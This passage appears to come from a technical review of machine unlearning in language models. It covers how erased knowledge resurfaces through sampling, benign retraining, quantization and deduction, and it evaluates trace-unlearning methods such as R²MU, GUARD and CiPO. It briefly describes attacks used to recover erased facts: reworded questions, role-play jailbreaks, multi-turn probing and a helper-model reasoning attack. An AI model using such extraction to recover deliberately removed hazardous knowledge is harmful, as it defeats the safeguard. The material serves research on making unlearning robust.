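| PALU (evens out the most probable tokens at the start of an answer) | 4.0% | 51.8% | 30.3% |
| Attention shifting (turns attention away from important words) | 78.1% | 96.0% | 90.8% |

No method has a consistent rate except attention shifting, which did badly throughout. Gradient ascent's rate, for example, ranges from 18% to 83%. Qian and colleagues tuned each method separately for each model, so the differences may depend as much on how strongly they applied the unlearning as on the method.

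These rates aren't compared with a control that was never exposed to the facts, and some of the recovered facts are probably guesses. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing an answer, it has a 41% chance of getting it at least once in five tries. The judge also accepts any response that contains the right answer, so a list of several candidates can pass. Guessing might explain rates near 40%, but it can't easily explain rates of 80% or 90%.

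Indirect questions about the same facts had higher recovery rates in 14 of the 18 combinations of method and model. Guessing could have raised these rates too. One question asks on which continent a person held citizenship, and someone picking at random from six continents has a 60% chance of being right at least once in five tries.

### Training an unlearned model further

Thinking and sampling don't change a model's weights, but further training does, and it can bring back removed knowledge even when the training material is unrelated to that knowledge. In 2026, a researcher trained six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Each version had unlearned hazardous biology through a different method. The table shows their scores before and after the mathematics training. The original model scored 73.2% on the WMDP biology questions.

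| Unlearning method | WMDP biology, before | WMDP biology, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| ILU-RMU (a variant of RMU) | 34.0% | 57.8% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| NPO-ILU (a variant of NPO) | 27.2% | 44.3% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| IDK-AP (trains "I don't know" answers) | 35.2% | 40.4% | 47.3% | 41.1% |
| GradDiff (gradient ascent with a retain loss) | 26.4% | 54.1% | 24.9% | 54.7% |

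After training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the RMU model regained 92% of the accuracy it had lost. These problems can't have taught it any virology, so most of that knowledge must still have been in the weights. This suggests that RMU mainly blocked recall in Wang and colleagues' reasoning models and didn't destroy the facts, although the GSM8K result comes from a different model.

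All six biology scores rose, but the researcher counts only five as possible recoveries. GradDiff had damaged the sixth model so badly that it scored at chance on MMLU. The new training repaired that model generally, so its gain may have little to do with biology.

Some of the other gains are also doubtful. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on these biology questions, so a model that regained only ordinary test-taking habits could reach 40% or 44%, and perhaps 49%. The test compared the probabilities of the four options and didn't require the model to write anything. Both NPO models wrote incoherent text when asked to write. The researcher gave the original Llama model the same mathematics training for comparison, but had no control model that had never learned the biology.

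The researcher also read some of the models' explanations for recovered answers in a separate experiment on the same models, without GSM8K training. Only 40% of those from the RMU model and 47% of those from ILU-RMU supported the answer. That experiment removed one direction from the model's activations, calculated from the difference between the original and unlearned models on forget text. A smaller check after the GSM8K training found a similar pattern, but the grader knew which model had written each explanation.

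The published percentages are consistent with groups of 30 explanations. If the groups were that small, the true share behind the 40% could be from about 25% to 58%. Even for questions that the models got right both before and after the change, only 60–63% of explanations supported the answer. Much of the bad reasoning therefore seems to be damage from unlearning, and it doesn't show that the recovered answers were lucky guesses.

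None of this was training in extended reasoning, and the models answered the test without thinking first. But it suggests that a developer who trains an unlearned model on mathematics could accidentally undo the unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the same effect more generally and sets out the comparison that the GSM8K experiment lacked. In that comparison, someone retrains a model without the removed material and then gives it the same harmless training, after which the material ideally shouldn't appear.

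Unlearned models relearn quickly, which also suggests that their old weights still hold something useful. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), the researchers unlearned Korean in one experiment and multiplication and division in another. They then trained a new model from random weights to imitate the unlearned one. The copy behaved in the same way but relearned the removed skill much more slowly, so imitation evidently did not pass on most of whatever had made relearning quick.

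No published experiment appears to have trained an unlearned model to reason at length, whether with reinforcement learning or on a stronger model's traces, and then tested it for the removed knowledge. *LEMUR* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text, and found that those trained to reason with reinforcement learning leaked markedly more in their traces than the models they were built from. But their reasoning training came before any unlearning, so the comparison doesn't show whether such training would recover knowledge that had already been removed. It might, since reinforcement learning improved recall in the ordinary model that Ma and Hewitt trained, and it could do the same for an unlearned model that still stored the facts.

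## Working out an erased fact from facts that were kept

Training on mathematics can recover an unlearned fact only if the weights still hold it. But a model that has completely lost the date of the Oskerby ferry disaster could work it out from what it knows about the bridge, which opened in the same year.

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, turned this point into a stricter standard called deep unlearning. Let $\mathcal{K}$ be the facts a model knew, $U$ the facts that unlearning removed, and $\mathcal{R}$ a set of inference rules. The deductive closure $\Omega$ contains the remaining facts and everything that follows from them by applying the rules as often as necessary. The model has deeply unlearned a fact $k$ if

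$$k\notin\Omega(\mathcal{K}\setminus U,\;\mathcal{R})$$

Erasing only $k$ meets this standard if the facts left in the model don't imply $k$. Otherwise, the developer also has to erase some of the facts that imply it.

Deep unlearning is stricter than the usual goal of unlearning, which is to match a model retrained without the forget set. If the forget set contains only the date of the sinking, a retrained model could still deduce the date from what it learned about the bridge. By the usual standard, a model's ability to deduce the date doesn't necessarily mean that the unlearning method failed. The developer may have chosen too small a forget set, which still leaves the date exposed.

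### Choosing which supports to erase

Wu and colleagues give the example of a woman named Camila Flores, whose child is Wyatt Ross. A model that forgets this may still know that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. One of the rules for their invented families makes a husband's child the wife's child as well, so these two facts reveal the erased one. (In real families, second marriages would make the rule unreliable.)

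In most families, there is more than one way to work out an erased fact. Suppose the model also knows that Wyatt's mother is Camila, that his sister is Iris, and that Iris's mother is Camila.

| Facts the model kept | Why they reveal the erased fact | What the developer must erase |
|---|---|---|
| Camila's husband is Xavier; Wyatt's father is Xavier | A husband's child is also his wife's | Either fact |
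| Wyatt's mother is Camila | It is the same fact in reverse | This fact |
| Wyatt's sister is Iris; Iris's mother is Camila | Sisters and brothers share a mother | Either fact |

To break all three routes, the developer has to erase one fact from each, in addition to the target. There are $2\times1\times2=4$ ways to choose these three facts. Erasing the marriage leaves the model unable to name Camila's husband. Erasing who Wyatt's father is preserves the marriage but removes a fact about Wyatt, who may never have asked for a deletion.

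The supporting facts can themselves be worked out from other facts. If the model still knows that Xavier's wife is Camila, it can work out that Camila's husband is Xavier, so a developer who erases the second fact has to erase the first too. In the family trees that Wu and colleagues built, hiding one fact could take more than ten erasures. They also wrote a program to search for minimal sets of facts to erase, meaning sets that would no longer hide the target fact if the developer kept any fact in them. For more than half of the facts, it found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets.

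### What it costs to erase the supports

To test ordinary unlearning methods against this standard, Wu and colleagues trained four models, the largest with 8 billion weights, on 400 family relationships among 100 invented people and 300 biographical details about them, such as jobs and birthplaces. They tried to remove 55 of the family relationships, one at a time, with four methods, including gradient ascent and NPO.

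They scored each attempt in two ways. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method erased, using whichever set $U^*$ gives the highest score:

$$\text{recall}=\max_{U^*}\frac{|U\cap U^*|}{|U^*|}$$

Accuracy is the share of all facts outside that set that the model kept.

No method reached 0.8 on both scores with any of the models. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B came closest, keeping 77% of the other facts when recall was at least 0.8. The model therefore lost roughly 160 other facts, and the target fact was still not necessarily hidden. The losses were heaviest among family relationships, which are most like the target.

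Under the definition of deep unlearning, any recall below 1, even 0.8, leaves the target deducible, because a model needs only one remaining way to deduce it. Suppose a method erases the target, Wyatt's mother and Camila's marriage but leaves both facts about Iris. It has erased three of the four facts in a minimal set, for a recall of 0.75, but anyone can still deduce that Wyatt is Camila's child. Qian and colleagues report that a later version of the benchmark adds a separate measure of success.

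A developer could try to choose the supports more carefully. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, did this with facts from the Harry Potter novels already stored in two recent open models. Erasing the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may leave a model with the fact that Arthur is the father of both. For each model, the researchers picked the 100 target facts with the most supporting routes, about 32 each on Qwen3.5-27B.

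The method first queries the model about the people and things in the target fact and follows the connections in its answers. It also reads names from the model's internal activations that don't appear in those answers, which raised the number of valid routes found on Qwen from 2,218 to 2,618. It then uses a second model to filter out routes that don't support the target. Finally, it computes a minimum cut, the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every remaining route. Each fact's weight is the model's confidence in it, so the cut tends to leave high-confidence facts in place.

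The table compares three forget sets, each unlearned using NPO with a retain loss. Route disruption is 1 if unlearning broke every tested route and 0 if confidence in the routes didn't change. The next column gives the share of answers about nearby facts that stayed the same, and the last gives accuracy on reasoning tasks.

| Model and forget set | Facts erased | Route disruption | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning accuracy |
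|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, targets only | 100 | 0.555 | 94.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, minimum cut | 236 | 0.883 | 89.1% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, all supports found | 616 | 0.947 | 61.3% | 88.2% |
| Gemma4-31B, targets only | 100 | 0.387 | 92.6% | 77.8% |
| Gemma4-31B, minimum cut | 232 | 0.583 | 84.4% | 74.4% |
| Gemma4-31B, all supports found | 639 | 0.999 | 19.6% | 66.2% |

Erasing all the supporting facts can ruin a model. Doing this to Gemma with plain gradient ascent disrupted every route to the erased facts, but the model then gave none of its original answers about nearby facts and solved none of the reasoning tasks. Erasing only the minimum cut avoided most of this damage but left many more routes intact.

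Some of the cut's advantage comes from training on more examples. When the target-only version also used 236 examples, it achieved between a third and three quarters of the cut's improvement on Qwen, depending on the unlearning method. The rest presumably comes from choosing the right facts.

The disruption score is an average over routes, so, like recall, it can be high while most targets can still be deduced. If each target had 32 routes and unlearning broke 95% of them, a typical target would still have one or two open. The method also became less effective as the number of targets grew. Average disruption across five unlearning methods on Qwen fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200.

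How much to erase depends partly on what the developer wants. Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Breaking Chains* that facts are so interconnected that removing everything connected to a target could erase much of what a model knows. A company honouring one person's erasure request might reasonably accept that a determined user could still deduce a detail from public facts about relatives. For hazardous knowledge, it might instead erase a whole subject and accept the wider loss of knowledge.

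### Inference by an outside judge

Outside invented family trees, the facts a model keeps often make an erased fact likely without proving it. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) accounted for this in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* by using a language model as a judge instead of fixed rules. They selected 200 real facts for each of two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, and applied several unlearning methods. They then collected related statements that each model still affirmed, and OpenAI's o4-mini rated from 0 to 5 how strongly those statements supported the erased fact.

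Unlearning scored lower by this measure than when the researchers tested only the erased fact. The drop in effectiveness was at least 20% in most settings and over 30% in more than half. For example, the effectiveness of one version of NPO on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.39 to 0.24, on a scale where 1 means complete removal.

In one case, a model had apparently lost the fact that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building in Toronto. Its outputs still indicated that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the erased fact from these two. The inference is sensible but not certain, because property companies own buildings by many architects.

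Wei and colleagues read the judge's reasoning in 50 cases and found that it relied only on the statements supplied. Its ratings also agreed well with those of three doctoral students. The judge's success doesn't mean that the unlearned model could do the same, because the researchers used a public database to decide which statements to test and then gave the judge the useful ones. A model working alone would have to retrieve the right supporting facts and combine them.

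None of the experiments described so far had an unlearned model do the deduction. Wu and colleagues applied the rules themselves, while Wang, Niu and colleagues measured the model's confidence in each supporting fact separately. These tests show what someone could infer from a model's remaining knowledge. For a simple family relationship, anyone who has extracted the two facts about Xavier can combine them without the model's help. The model's own reasoning would matter more when the deduction is long or requires expertise.

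### Questions that depend on an erased fact

Other researchers have put multi-step questions to the unlearned model itself, but most of these tests don't ask it to work out the erased fact. They erase a fact in the middle of a chain of facts and ask for the one at the end. Choi and colleagues give the example of asking for the birthplace of Tesla's chief executive after the model has unlearned who the chief executive is. If the model has really lost that fact, it shouldn't be able to answer.

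Researchers used NPO to unlearn about 500 facts in Llama-3.1-8B while also training the model on facts to keep. They measured accuracy by how often the model ranked the correct answer first. Accuracy fell from 99.2% to 66.8% on direct questions about the erased facts, but only from 98.1% to 90.0% on multi-step questions that depended on them. Some of that smaller drop was general damage, because accuracy also fell from 98.3% to 95.4% on multi-step questions that didn't depend on erased facts.

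Most of these multi-step questions depended on one erased fact. If the model had to recall that fact to answer, it should have got about two thirds of the questions right, plus perhaps a few by lucky guessing. It got nine tenths right, so it must often have answered correctly without being able to state the erased fact when asked directly.

Qian and colleagues extended this kind of test in August 2026, using six patterns of inference, three models and the six unlearning methods whose recovery rates under repeated sampling appear in the previous section. The examples below mostly follow their published samples, but the one about Mark Twain is made up.

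| Pattern | Logical form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chain (hypothetical syllogism) | A implies B, and B implies C, so A implies C | On which continent was Louis Joseph, a French citizen, a citizen? |
| Rule (modus ponens) | A implies B, and A is true, so B is true | What is Harry Potter's job as a Quidditch Seeker? |
| Reverse rule (modus tollens) | A implies B, and B is false, so A is false | If all Dumbledore's students learn advanced magic and X won't, what follows? |
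| Elimination (disjunctive syllogism) | A or B is true, and A is false, so B is true | If Scrimgeour isn't the Minister for Magic, who is? |
| Other name (Leibniz's law) | x and y are the same, so what is true of x is true of y | When was Samuel Clemens born, if the model unlearned Mark Twain's birth date? |
| Shared property (conjunctive composition) | x and y are both A | What do Hedwig and Pigwidgeon have in common? |

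In the real chain question, the wording doesn't mention France, so the model has to supply that link.

The models found some patterns harder than others even before unlearning, so Qian and colleagues measure the relative fall in accuracy. For a set of questions $Q_n$, with $\theta_p$ for the original model and $\theta_u$ for the unlearned one, forget quality is

$$FQ=1-\frac{\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_u,Q_n)}{\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_p,Q_n)}$$

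Forget quality is the percentage by which unlearning reduces a model's accuracy. If a model answered 60% of the questions correctly before unlearning and 30% after, its forget quality is 50. A negative score means that accuracy rose.

| Model and method | Direct | Chain | Rule | Reverse rule | Elimination | Other name | Shared property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, task vector | 59.0 | 63.5 | 52.7 | 27.6 | 34.9 | 39.8 | 69.4 |
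| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 6.8 | 10.6 | 81.3 | 81.6 | 87.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, attention shifting | 5.8 | −16.3 | −54.8 | −43.9 | 71.0 | 61.5 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, PALU | 80.4 | 67.4 | 62.9 | −0.9 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, gradient ascent | 29.3 | 24.1 | 29.8 | 84.0 | 7.4 | 25.5 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, NPO | 58.9 | 65.9 | 55.0 | 41.8 | 15.9 | 50.0 | 66.1 |

Earlier benchmarks mostly relied on chained questions, which can make unlearning look more thorough than it is on other patterns. Task-vector unlearning on Llama scored 63.5 on chains but 27.6 on reverse rules. PALU cut Qwen3-14B's accuracy on direct questions by four fifths, but the model's accuracy on reverse rules rose very slightly.

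But indirect questions don't consistently reveal more remaining knowledge than direct ones. RMU on Llama scored only 22.0 on direct questions and 87.9 on shared properties, which means the model still answered most direct questions but almost none that required finding something two subjects had in common. Across all 108 combinations of model, method and pattern, accuracy fell less on indirect questions than on direct ones in 62 and more in 45. A developer who tested only one kind of question could overestimate or underestimate how much the model had forgotten.

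Some of the most striking scores may have little to do with memory. The sample question about Dumbledore's students includes both the rule and the fact that X doesn't fit it. A model that had never heard of Dumbledore could conclude that X isn't a student. Forgetting the books shouldn't affect the answer, so PALU's score of −0.9 on reverse rules may only mean that the model could still reason from premises it was given. The Quidditch question also states one of its premises, that Harry is a Seeker.

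The chain questions depend on an erased fact, but a correct answer doesn't reveal it. A user can't learn from the answer "Europe" that Louis Joseph was French. Correct answers therefore show that an erased fact still influences the model's answers, but not that the model has worked the fact out from others.

It is also not entirely clear what the published scores cover. Qian and colleagues used two datasets, one of real-world facts and one from the Harry Potter books, but they don't name either in their results table. In the text, they report a forget quality of 93.0 for PALU on Llama, which is higher than any of PALU's seven scores in the table.

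The paper doesn't report whether the two Qwen models had thinking switched on. Before unlearning, they answered 60.6% and 64.3% of the multi-step questions correctly, while Llama, which isn't a reasoning model, answered 65.8%. With thinking on, the Qwen models would probably have beaten Llama, so it may well have been off. Either way, the experiment didn't compare the two settings, so it can't show how much extended reasoning helps.

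### When another model does the reasoning

Step-by-step reasoning plays a more obvious part in *Step-by-Step Reasoning Attack* (Sinha, Baser and colleagues, 2025), which reports that 62.5% of its generated questions drew erased Harry Potter facts from an unlearned Llama model. However, the reasoning came from a helper model that still had knowledge of the books. The helper generated step-by-step explanations of the answers, which the researchers turned into new questions for the unlearned model.

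The unlearned model therefore didn't recover anything by reasoning. The attack shows that a knowledgeable helper can find questions the unlearning failed to cover, though someone with such a helper could ask it for the fact directly.

The headline figure also overstates the typical result. It matches the rate for the most direct type of question with an unlearning method called Opt-Out, whose overall rate was 43%. The paper's abstract attributes the figure to another method, WHP, whose overall rate was 34%. The researchers also counted failures generously, giving RMU a failure rate of 100% although its published sample answer is gibberish that mostly repeats animal names.

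### Deducing an answer or remembering it

A correct answer to a multi-step question doesn't prove that the model took the steps, because it may have learned the answer directly. One question used in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could recall that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Games that year. It could also answer "the United States" because that name often appears near hers, or because it is a common answer to questions about countries.

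The researchers found that 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset were open to shortcuts like these. They built a new set of 7,232 questions by searching about 4.8 billion documents and keeping only questions whose subject and answer never appeared in the same document. When scoring a model, they left out questions it might guess without seeing the subject's name. They also counted only questions for which the model knew both separate facts, and required it to answer without writing the intermediate step.

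With the shortcuts removed, success depended heavily on the type of intermediate fact. The best models answered over 80% of the questions when that fact was a country but only about 6% when it was a year. The models did much better when they wrote out their reasoning, and the difference between types shrank. Thinking could therefore matter a great deal for deriving an erased fact, because a model that knows two facts may be unable to combine them until it has written one down.

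An experiment with controlled training data suggests that immediate deduction is even rarer. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested models on questions such as when someone's closest friend was born. Models often failed to answer these in one pass even when they got 97% of the separate facts right. When the training data also included text that combined facts, models got better at new questions about the people in that text, but not about anyone else.

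These findings offer another explanation for the results of Choi and colleagues. Their questions were about real people and organisations, so the model may have read many of the combined answers during its original training. For example, a biography could mention both Tesla and Pretoria. After unlearning the name of Tesla's chief executive, the model might still associate the company with the city, without deducing anything.

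The "erased" link may also have still been in the model. Qian and colleagues rounded the weights of their unlearned models to four bits, a common way to make a model smaller. Rounding can't add new facts to a model, but on Llama it restored 85.7% of the direct answers that gradient ascent had suppressed and 82.3% of those that NPO had suppressed. Unlearning had apparently changed the weights so little that rounding cancelled most of its effect. Such a model could answer a chained question by recalling the supposedly missing link.

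### How to tell them apart

The controls that Yang, Kassner and colleagues used would rule out many stored answers, but an unlearned model was once trained on the target and may still retain it. Invented facts make it easier to tell a retained answer from a derived one. A researcher could train a model on the date of the Oskerby sinking and the two facts about the bridge, then make it unlearn the date. A control model trained only on the facts about the bridge would show how often derivation alone leads to the date.

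The researcher could also remove one of the facts about the bridge from both models. A model that derived the date should then fail, while one that retained it could still succeed.

Changing a premise would reveal more than removing it. Suppose further training changes the unlearned model's date for the bridge's opening to 1934, but leaves intact the fact that the ferry sank the year the bridge opened. A model that derives the date of the sinking will now answer 1934. A model that retains the original fact may answer 1931, or alternate between the two years in its trace. The researcher would have to check that the new training hadn't revived the old date, for example by giving another copy of the model the same amount of training on an unrelated bridge.

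Reading the trace wouldn't show whether the model worked out 1931 or recalled it. Even if the model mentions the bridge before it gives 1931, that mention might only have helped it recall the answer, as related facts did for the ordinary models that Gekhman and colleagues tested.

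## Unlearning methods that act on the reasoning itself

A removed date can appear in a model's reasoning trace whether the model recalls it or works it out, and standard unlearning often leaves it there. Since 2025, researchers have published at least six methods that aim to remove unlearned information from the trace as well as the answer. Four change the model's weights, and the other two instead edit the output while the model runs.

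If a removed fact doesn't appear in the reasoning trace, the model may have lost it or may only have stopped writing it down. Tests of these methods have mostly measured what the model writes, so their results are much better evidence about its output than about what its weights still encode.

### Scrambling the traces

Wang and colleagues first tried adding a penalty to RMU that made the model less likely to follow forget text with words such as "wait" and "but", which are common in long reasoning. In their 8B model, this only reduced the share of leaking traces from 19.71% to 19.56%, and it lowered the MATH-500 score by 6 points.

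Wang and colleagues' main method, R²MU, applies RMU to reasoning traces. The forget articles contain no traces, so the model has to generate them. Wang and colleagues split each article into $N$ equal pieces, attach the trace-opening marker to each piece, and collect the reasoning the model writes in response, $r_1,\dots,r_N$.

The training then combines three losses. The first is the ordinary RMU loss, $\ell_{\text{RMU}}$, which disrupts activations on the articles and preserves them on the retain set. The second pushes the activations on the collected traces toward a scaled random vector, as RMU does for the articles:

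$$\ell_{\text{unthink}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert M_\theta(r_i)-c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The third keeps the activations on mathematics traces close to those of the original model. These traces come from LIMO, a set of mathematics problems with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1:

$$\ell_{\text{CoT}}=\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{CoT}}}\big[\lVert M_\theta(r)-M_{\theta_0}(r)\rVert_2^2\big]$$

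The full objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\ell_{\text{RMU}}+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{unthink}}+\beta\,\ell_{\text{CoT}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the training disrupts the traces and $\beta$ how strongly it protects mathematical reasoning. The best balance was at $\alpha=\beta=1$. With $\beta$ at 0.25, accuracy on MATH-500 was 40%, compared with 84% at 1.

The table shows the results on WMDP. Reasoning accuracy is the average over MATH-500, AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions.

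| Model and method | Traces that leak | Correct WMDP answers | Reasoning accuracy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before unlearning | 72.5% | 61.8% | 52.7% | 53.0% |
| 8B, RMU | 19.7% | 30.7% | 49.5% | 46.0% |
| 8B, R²MU without the third loss | 1.0% | 32.4% | 0.0% | 45.6% |
| 8B, R²MU | 1.0% | 30.9% | 52.6% | 46.4% |
| 14B, before unlearning | 86.5% | 75.7% | 65.7% | 73.4% |
| 14B, RMU | 31.2% | 30.6% | 48.9% | 68.2% |
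| 14B, R²MU without the third loss | 0.8% | 31.0% | 16.9% | 68.2% |
| 14B, R²MU | 0.0% | 30.7% | 63.0% | 68.4% |

In the 8B model, leakage was 1.02% with R²MU, compared with 19.71% with RMU, and the model kept nearly all of its reasoning accuracy. R²MU was no better than RMU at removing correct answers, and it reduced general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, by about the same amount.

Without the third loss, the 8B model scored zero on all three reasoning tests. Random guessing would score 25% on GPQA Diamond, so the model can't have been giving usable answers. Yet its traces leaked at the same rate as those of the full method, 1.02%.

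The leak measure counts nonsense as success, so the full R²MU model might also be writing nonsense whenever biology comes up. The third loss prevents nonsense on mathematics but doesn't directly protect reasoning about biology. WMDP accuracy doesn't show whether this is happening either, because even the broken model scored 32.4%.

### What other groups found with R²MU

Several other groups have since run R²MU as a baseline for their own methods. Three tested it on R-TOFU's invented authors, and two of those found that it made the model produce nonsense.

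Maccoby and Wang used the settings that Wang and colleagues recommended. None of the 8B model's answers leaked, and its traces leaked almost nothing, but 95–100% of its outputs were incoherent. Many never closed the trace or gave an answer. One of these models produced the string of full stops and commas that scored so well for forgetting under R-TOFU's original measures.

Yan and colleagues introduced a score from 0 to 1 for how natural a model's output is after unlearning. The score is 0 if the text is gibberish or lacks the marker that closes the reasoning trace. Otherwise, a language model grades the output for coherent reasoning and the absence of invented facts. After unlearning with R²MU, an 8B model scored 0.02–0.03 and a 14B model scored 0.17–0.30, compared with at least 0.97 before unlearning. The disruption had spread from the reasoning to the point where the model should close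 its trace and begin its answer.

Li, Chen and Ding got a much milder result with the healthier starting model they had trained. When the model had to forget 10% of the authors, R²MU's forgetting scores were only 0.51 for answers and 0.57 for traces, but the model still solved 57% of the GSM8K problems, down from 62%. The three groups started from different models and may have applied the method at different strengths. The method appears sensitive to such choices, so a developer who uses it on new material can't count on the balance between forgetting and retained ability that Wang and colleagues found on WMDP.

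The closest thing to a replication of R²MU is on a different task, responding safely to harmful requests. Wang and colleagues also used R²MU to train models on STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 harmful requests with reasoning traces. The 8B model then responded safely 84% of the time on average, and the 14B model 86%. Yan and colleagues got 82% and 85% on the same three safety tests, but they found more damage to reasoning. In their 8B model, accuracy fell by 8 points on MATH-500 and 7 on GPQA, whereas Wang and colleagues had measured a 2-point loss on MATH-500 and a 3-point gain on GPQA.

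### Training the model to hesitate

A developer can keep the model from writing nonsense by training it on sensible replacement text. Yoon and colleagues did this with Reasoned IDK, which trains the model on hesitant reasoning traces and whose R-TOFU scores were given earlier. For the question about the Oskerby ferry, GPT-4o might write a trace that discusses the harbour and the weather, expresses doubt about the year and ends with "I don't know". The model trains on the whole sequence, along with ordinary examples from the retain set.

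With 1% of the authors to forget, Reasoned IDK did better on traces than either of the simpler refusals.

| Method | Answer forgetting | Trace forgetting | General usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer IDK (refusal in the answer only) | 0.918 | 0.082 | 0.679 |
| Direct IDK (flat refusal in trace and answer) | 0.343 | 0.407 | 0.695 |
| Reasoned IDK | 0.675 | 0.535 | 0.604 |

Yoon and colleagues rank Reasoned IDK first because it has the highest average across the three scores. But its forgetting is modest, which is hard to see from the average, and the method was much weaker at 10%. At 1%, it also left the model less useful than either of the other refusal methods did.

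Li, Chen and Ding got similar forgetting scores at 1% with their own starting model, 0.736 and 0.566, but that model could no longer solve any GSM8K problems. Their test on real public figures was even less encouraging. The 8B DeepSeek model's accuracy fell by 25 points on the questions to forget and by 29 points on the questions to keep. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B correctly answered under 1% of the questions to forget and none of the questions to keep, apparently because it had learned to refuse nearly everything about such people.

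The refusals also depend on how the question is worded. Zhou and colleagues report that rewording the questions reduced answer forgetting from 0.68 to 0.37 for a baseline they call preference optimization, though its other scores match those of Reasoned IDK. A model that had lost the facts would presumably do equally badly with either wording.

### Copying a guided model

Yan and colleagues' GUARD method also trains a model to hesitate and refuse, but it starts from the model's own reasoning. They sample the model's trace for each forget question, and a second model rewrites it in the same style so that it drifts into uncertainty before the removed fact appears.

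They don't train the weights on these rewritten traces straight away. First they freeze the model and learn a short sequence of vectors to place at the end of the question, which steers the model into writing the new trace and refusal. A trace is much longer than an answer, so they average the prediction loss over each part separately and give the two averages equal weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{CE}_{\text{trace}}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{CE}_{\text{answer}}$$

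A second loss keeps the guided model's predictions on the retain set close to the original model's. Yan and colleagues then train the model to give the same outputs without the vectors, so the finished model needs no special input.

When the 8B model had to forget 1% of the authors, GUARD scored 0.83 for answers, 0.63 for traces and 0.92 for naturalness. The scores were similar at 10% (0.87, 0.60 and 0.87). Average accuracy on general reasoning fell only from 48% to 47% after the model had forgotten 5% of the authors.

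Yan and colleagues then tried to recover the facts with reworded questions, jailbreak tactics such as role-play, and three-turn conversations. The answer score fell only from 0.84 to between 0.78 and 0.80, and the trace score from 0.62 to 0.58 or 0.59. Naturalness fell more, from 0.85 to 0.68 in the three-turn conversations.

These are the best results among the methods that change the weights, but GUARD's design gives reason to doubt that it erases much. The guided model has the same weights as the original, so it still stores every fact, and a few added vectors are enough to make it refuse. GUARD then trains the original weights to imitate that behaviour, which does not require removing the facts.

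The copies in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* were slow to relearn a removed skill, but they started from random weights and had never stored it. GUARD's copy starts with the facts already stored. Yan and colleagues describe the result as permanent, but they didn't test whether further training of the finished model would bring the facts back.

### Replacing the fact with a false one

A refusal can reveal that a developer removed something. Li, Chen and Ding avoid this with CiPO, which trains the model to produce a false answer and a believable trace that leads to it. They prompt the model to change the facts in the correct answer, then to write reasoning that supports the changed version. For the Oskerby ferry, the model might give 1934 as the answer and write a trace that refers to a storm that year.

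The model first trains directly on these false traces and answers. Preference training follows. In each round, the current model answers the forget questions again, and training raises the probability of the false response relative to the model's new response. If the new response mentions 1931 in a different way, it becomes the rejected example in the next round.

The repeated rounds matter, since the model had forgotten almost nothing after the direct training alone, and it forgot much less when the rejected examples stayed fixed.

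On R-TOFU at 1%, CiPO scored 0.549 for answers and 0.545 for traces. Reasoned IDK scored much higher on answers and slightly higher on traces. The comparison is probably unfair to CiPO, because a false answer can share most of its wording with the true one, which can make the model appear not to have forgotten. CiPO also did far less damage, as its model still solved 56% of the GSM8K problems while the Reasoned IDK model solved none.

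The results for real public figures don't depend on word overlap, because a language model judged both the answers and the traces.

| | 8B DeepSeek, before | 8B DeepSeek, after CiPO | DeepSeek-Qwen3-8B, before | DeepSeek-Qwen3-8B, after CiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on questions to forget | 80.0% | 31.8% | 82.2% | 34.1% |
| Trace leak grade | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Correct on questions to keep | 79.1% | 81.5% | 77.8% | 74.1% |

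CiPO is much more selective than the refusal methods, which failed on many questions they should still have been able to answer. But about a third of CiPO's answers about the targeted knowledge were still correct, so these figures don't support Li, Chen and Ding's claim that it completely removes knowledge from both traces and answers. Some of those correct answers may be guesses, but we can't tell how many without a control model that was never exposed to the knowledge.

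CiPO deliberately trains the model to give false answers. Someone who asks a company to delete their date of birth may not be happy if its model confidently gives a wrong one. And since the training only makes the false date more likely than the true one, a model could pass every test while still storing the true date.

### Editing the output at run time

STaR and REDaCT check for content targeted for unlearning while the model runs and change what the model writes. They do not remove that content from the weights.

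STaR, by Zhou and colleagues, first uses a classifier to detect whether a question concerns the forget set. If it does, the system retrieves the most similar forgotten example, compiles a list of forbidden phrases, and adds a safety instruction to the question. As the model generates its response, the system lowers the probability of tokens close in meaning to a forbidden phrase and sets the probability of any token that would complete one to zero.

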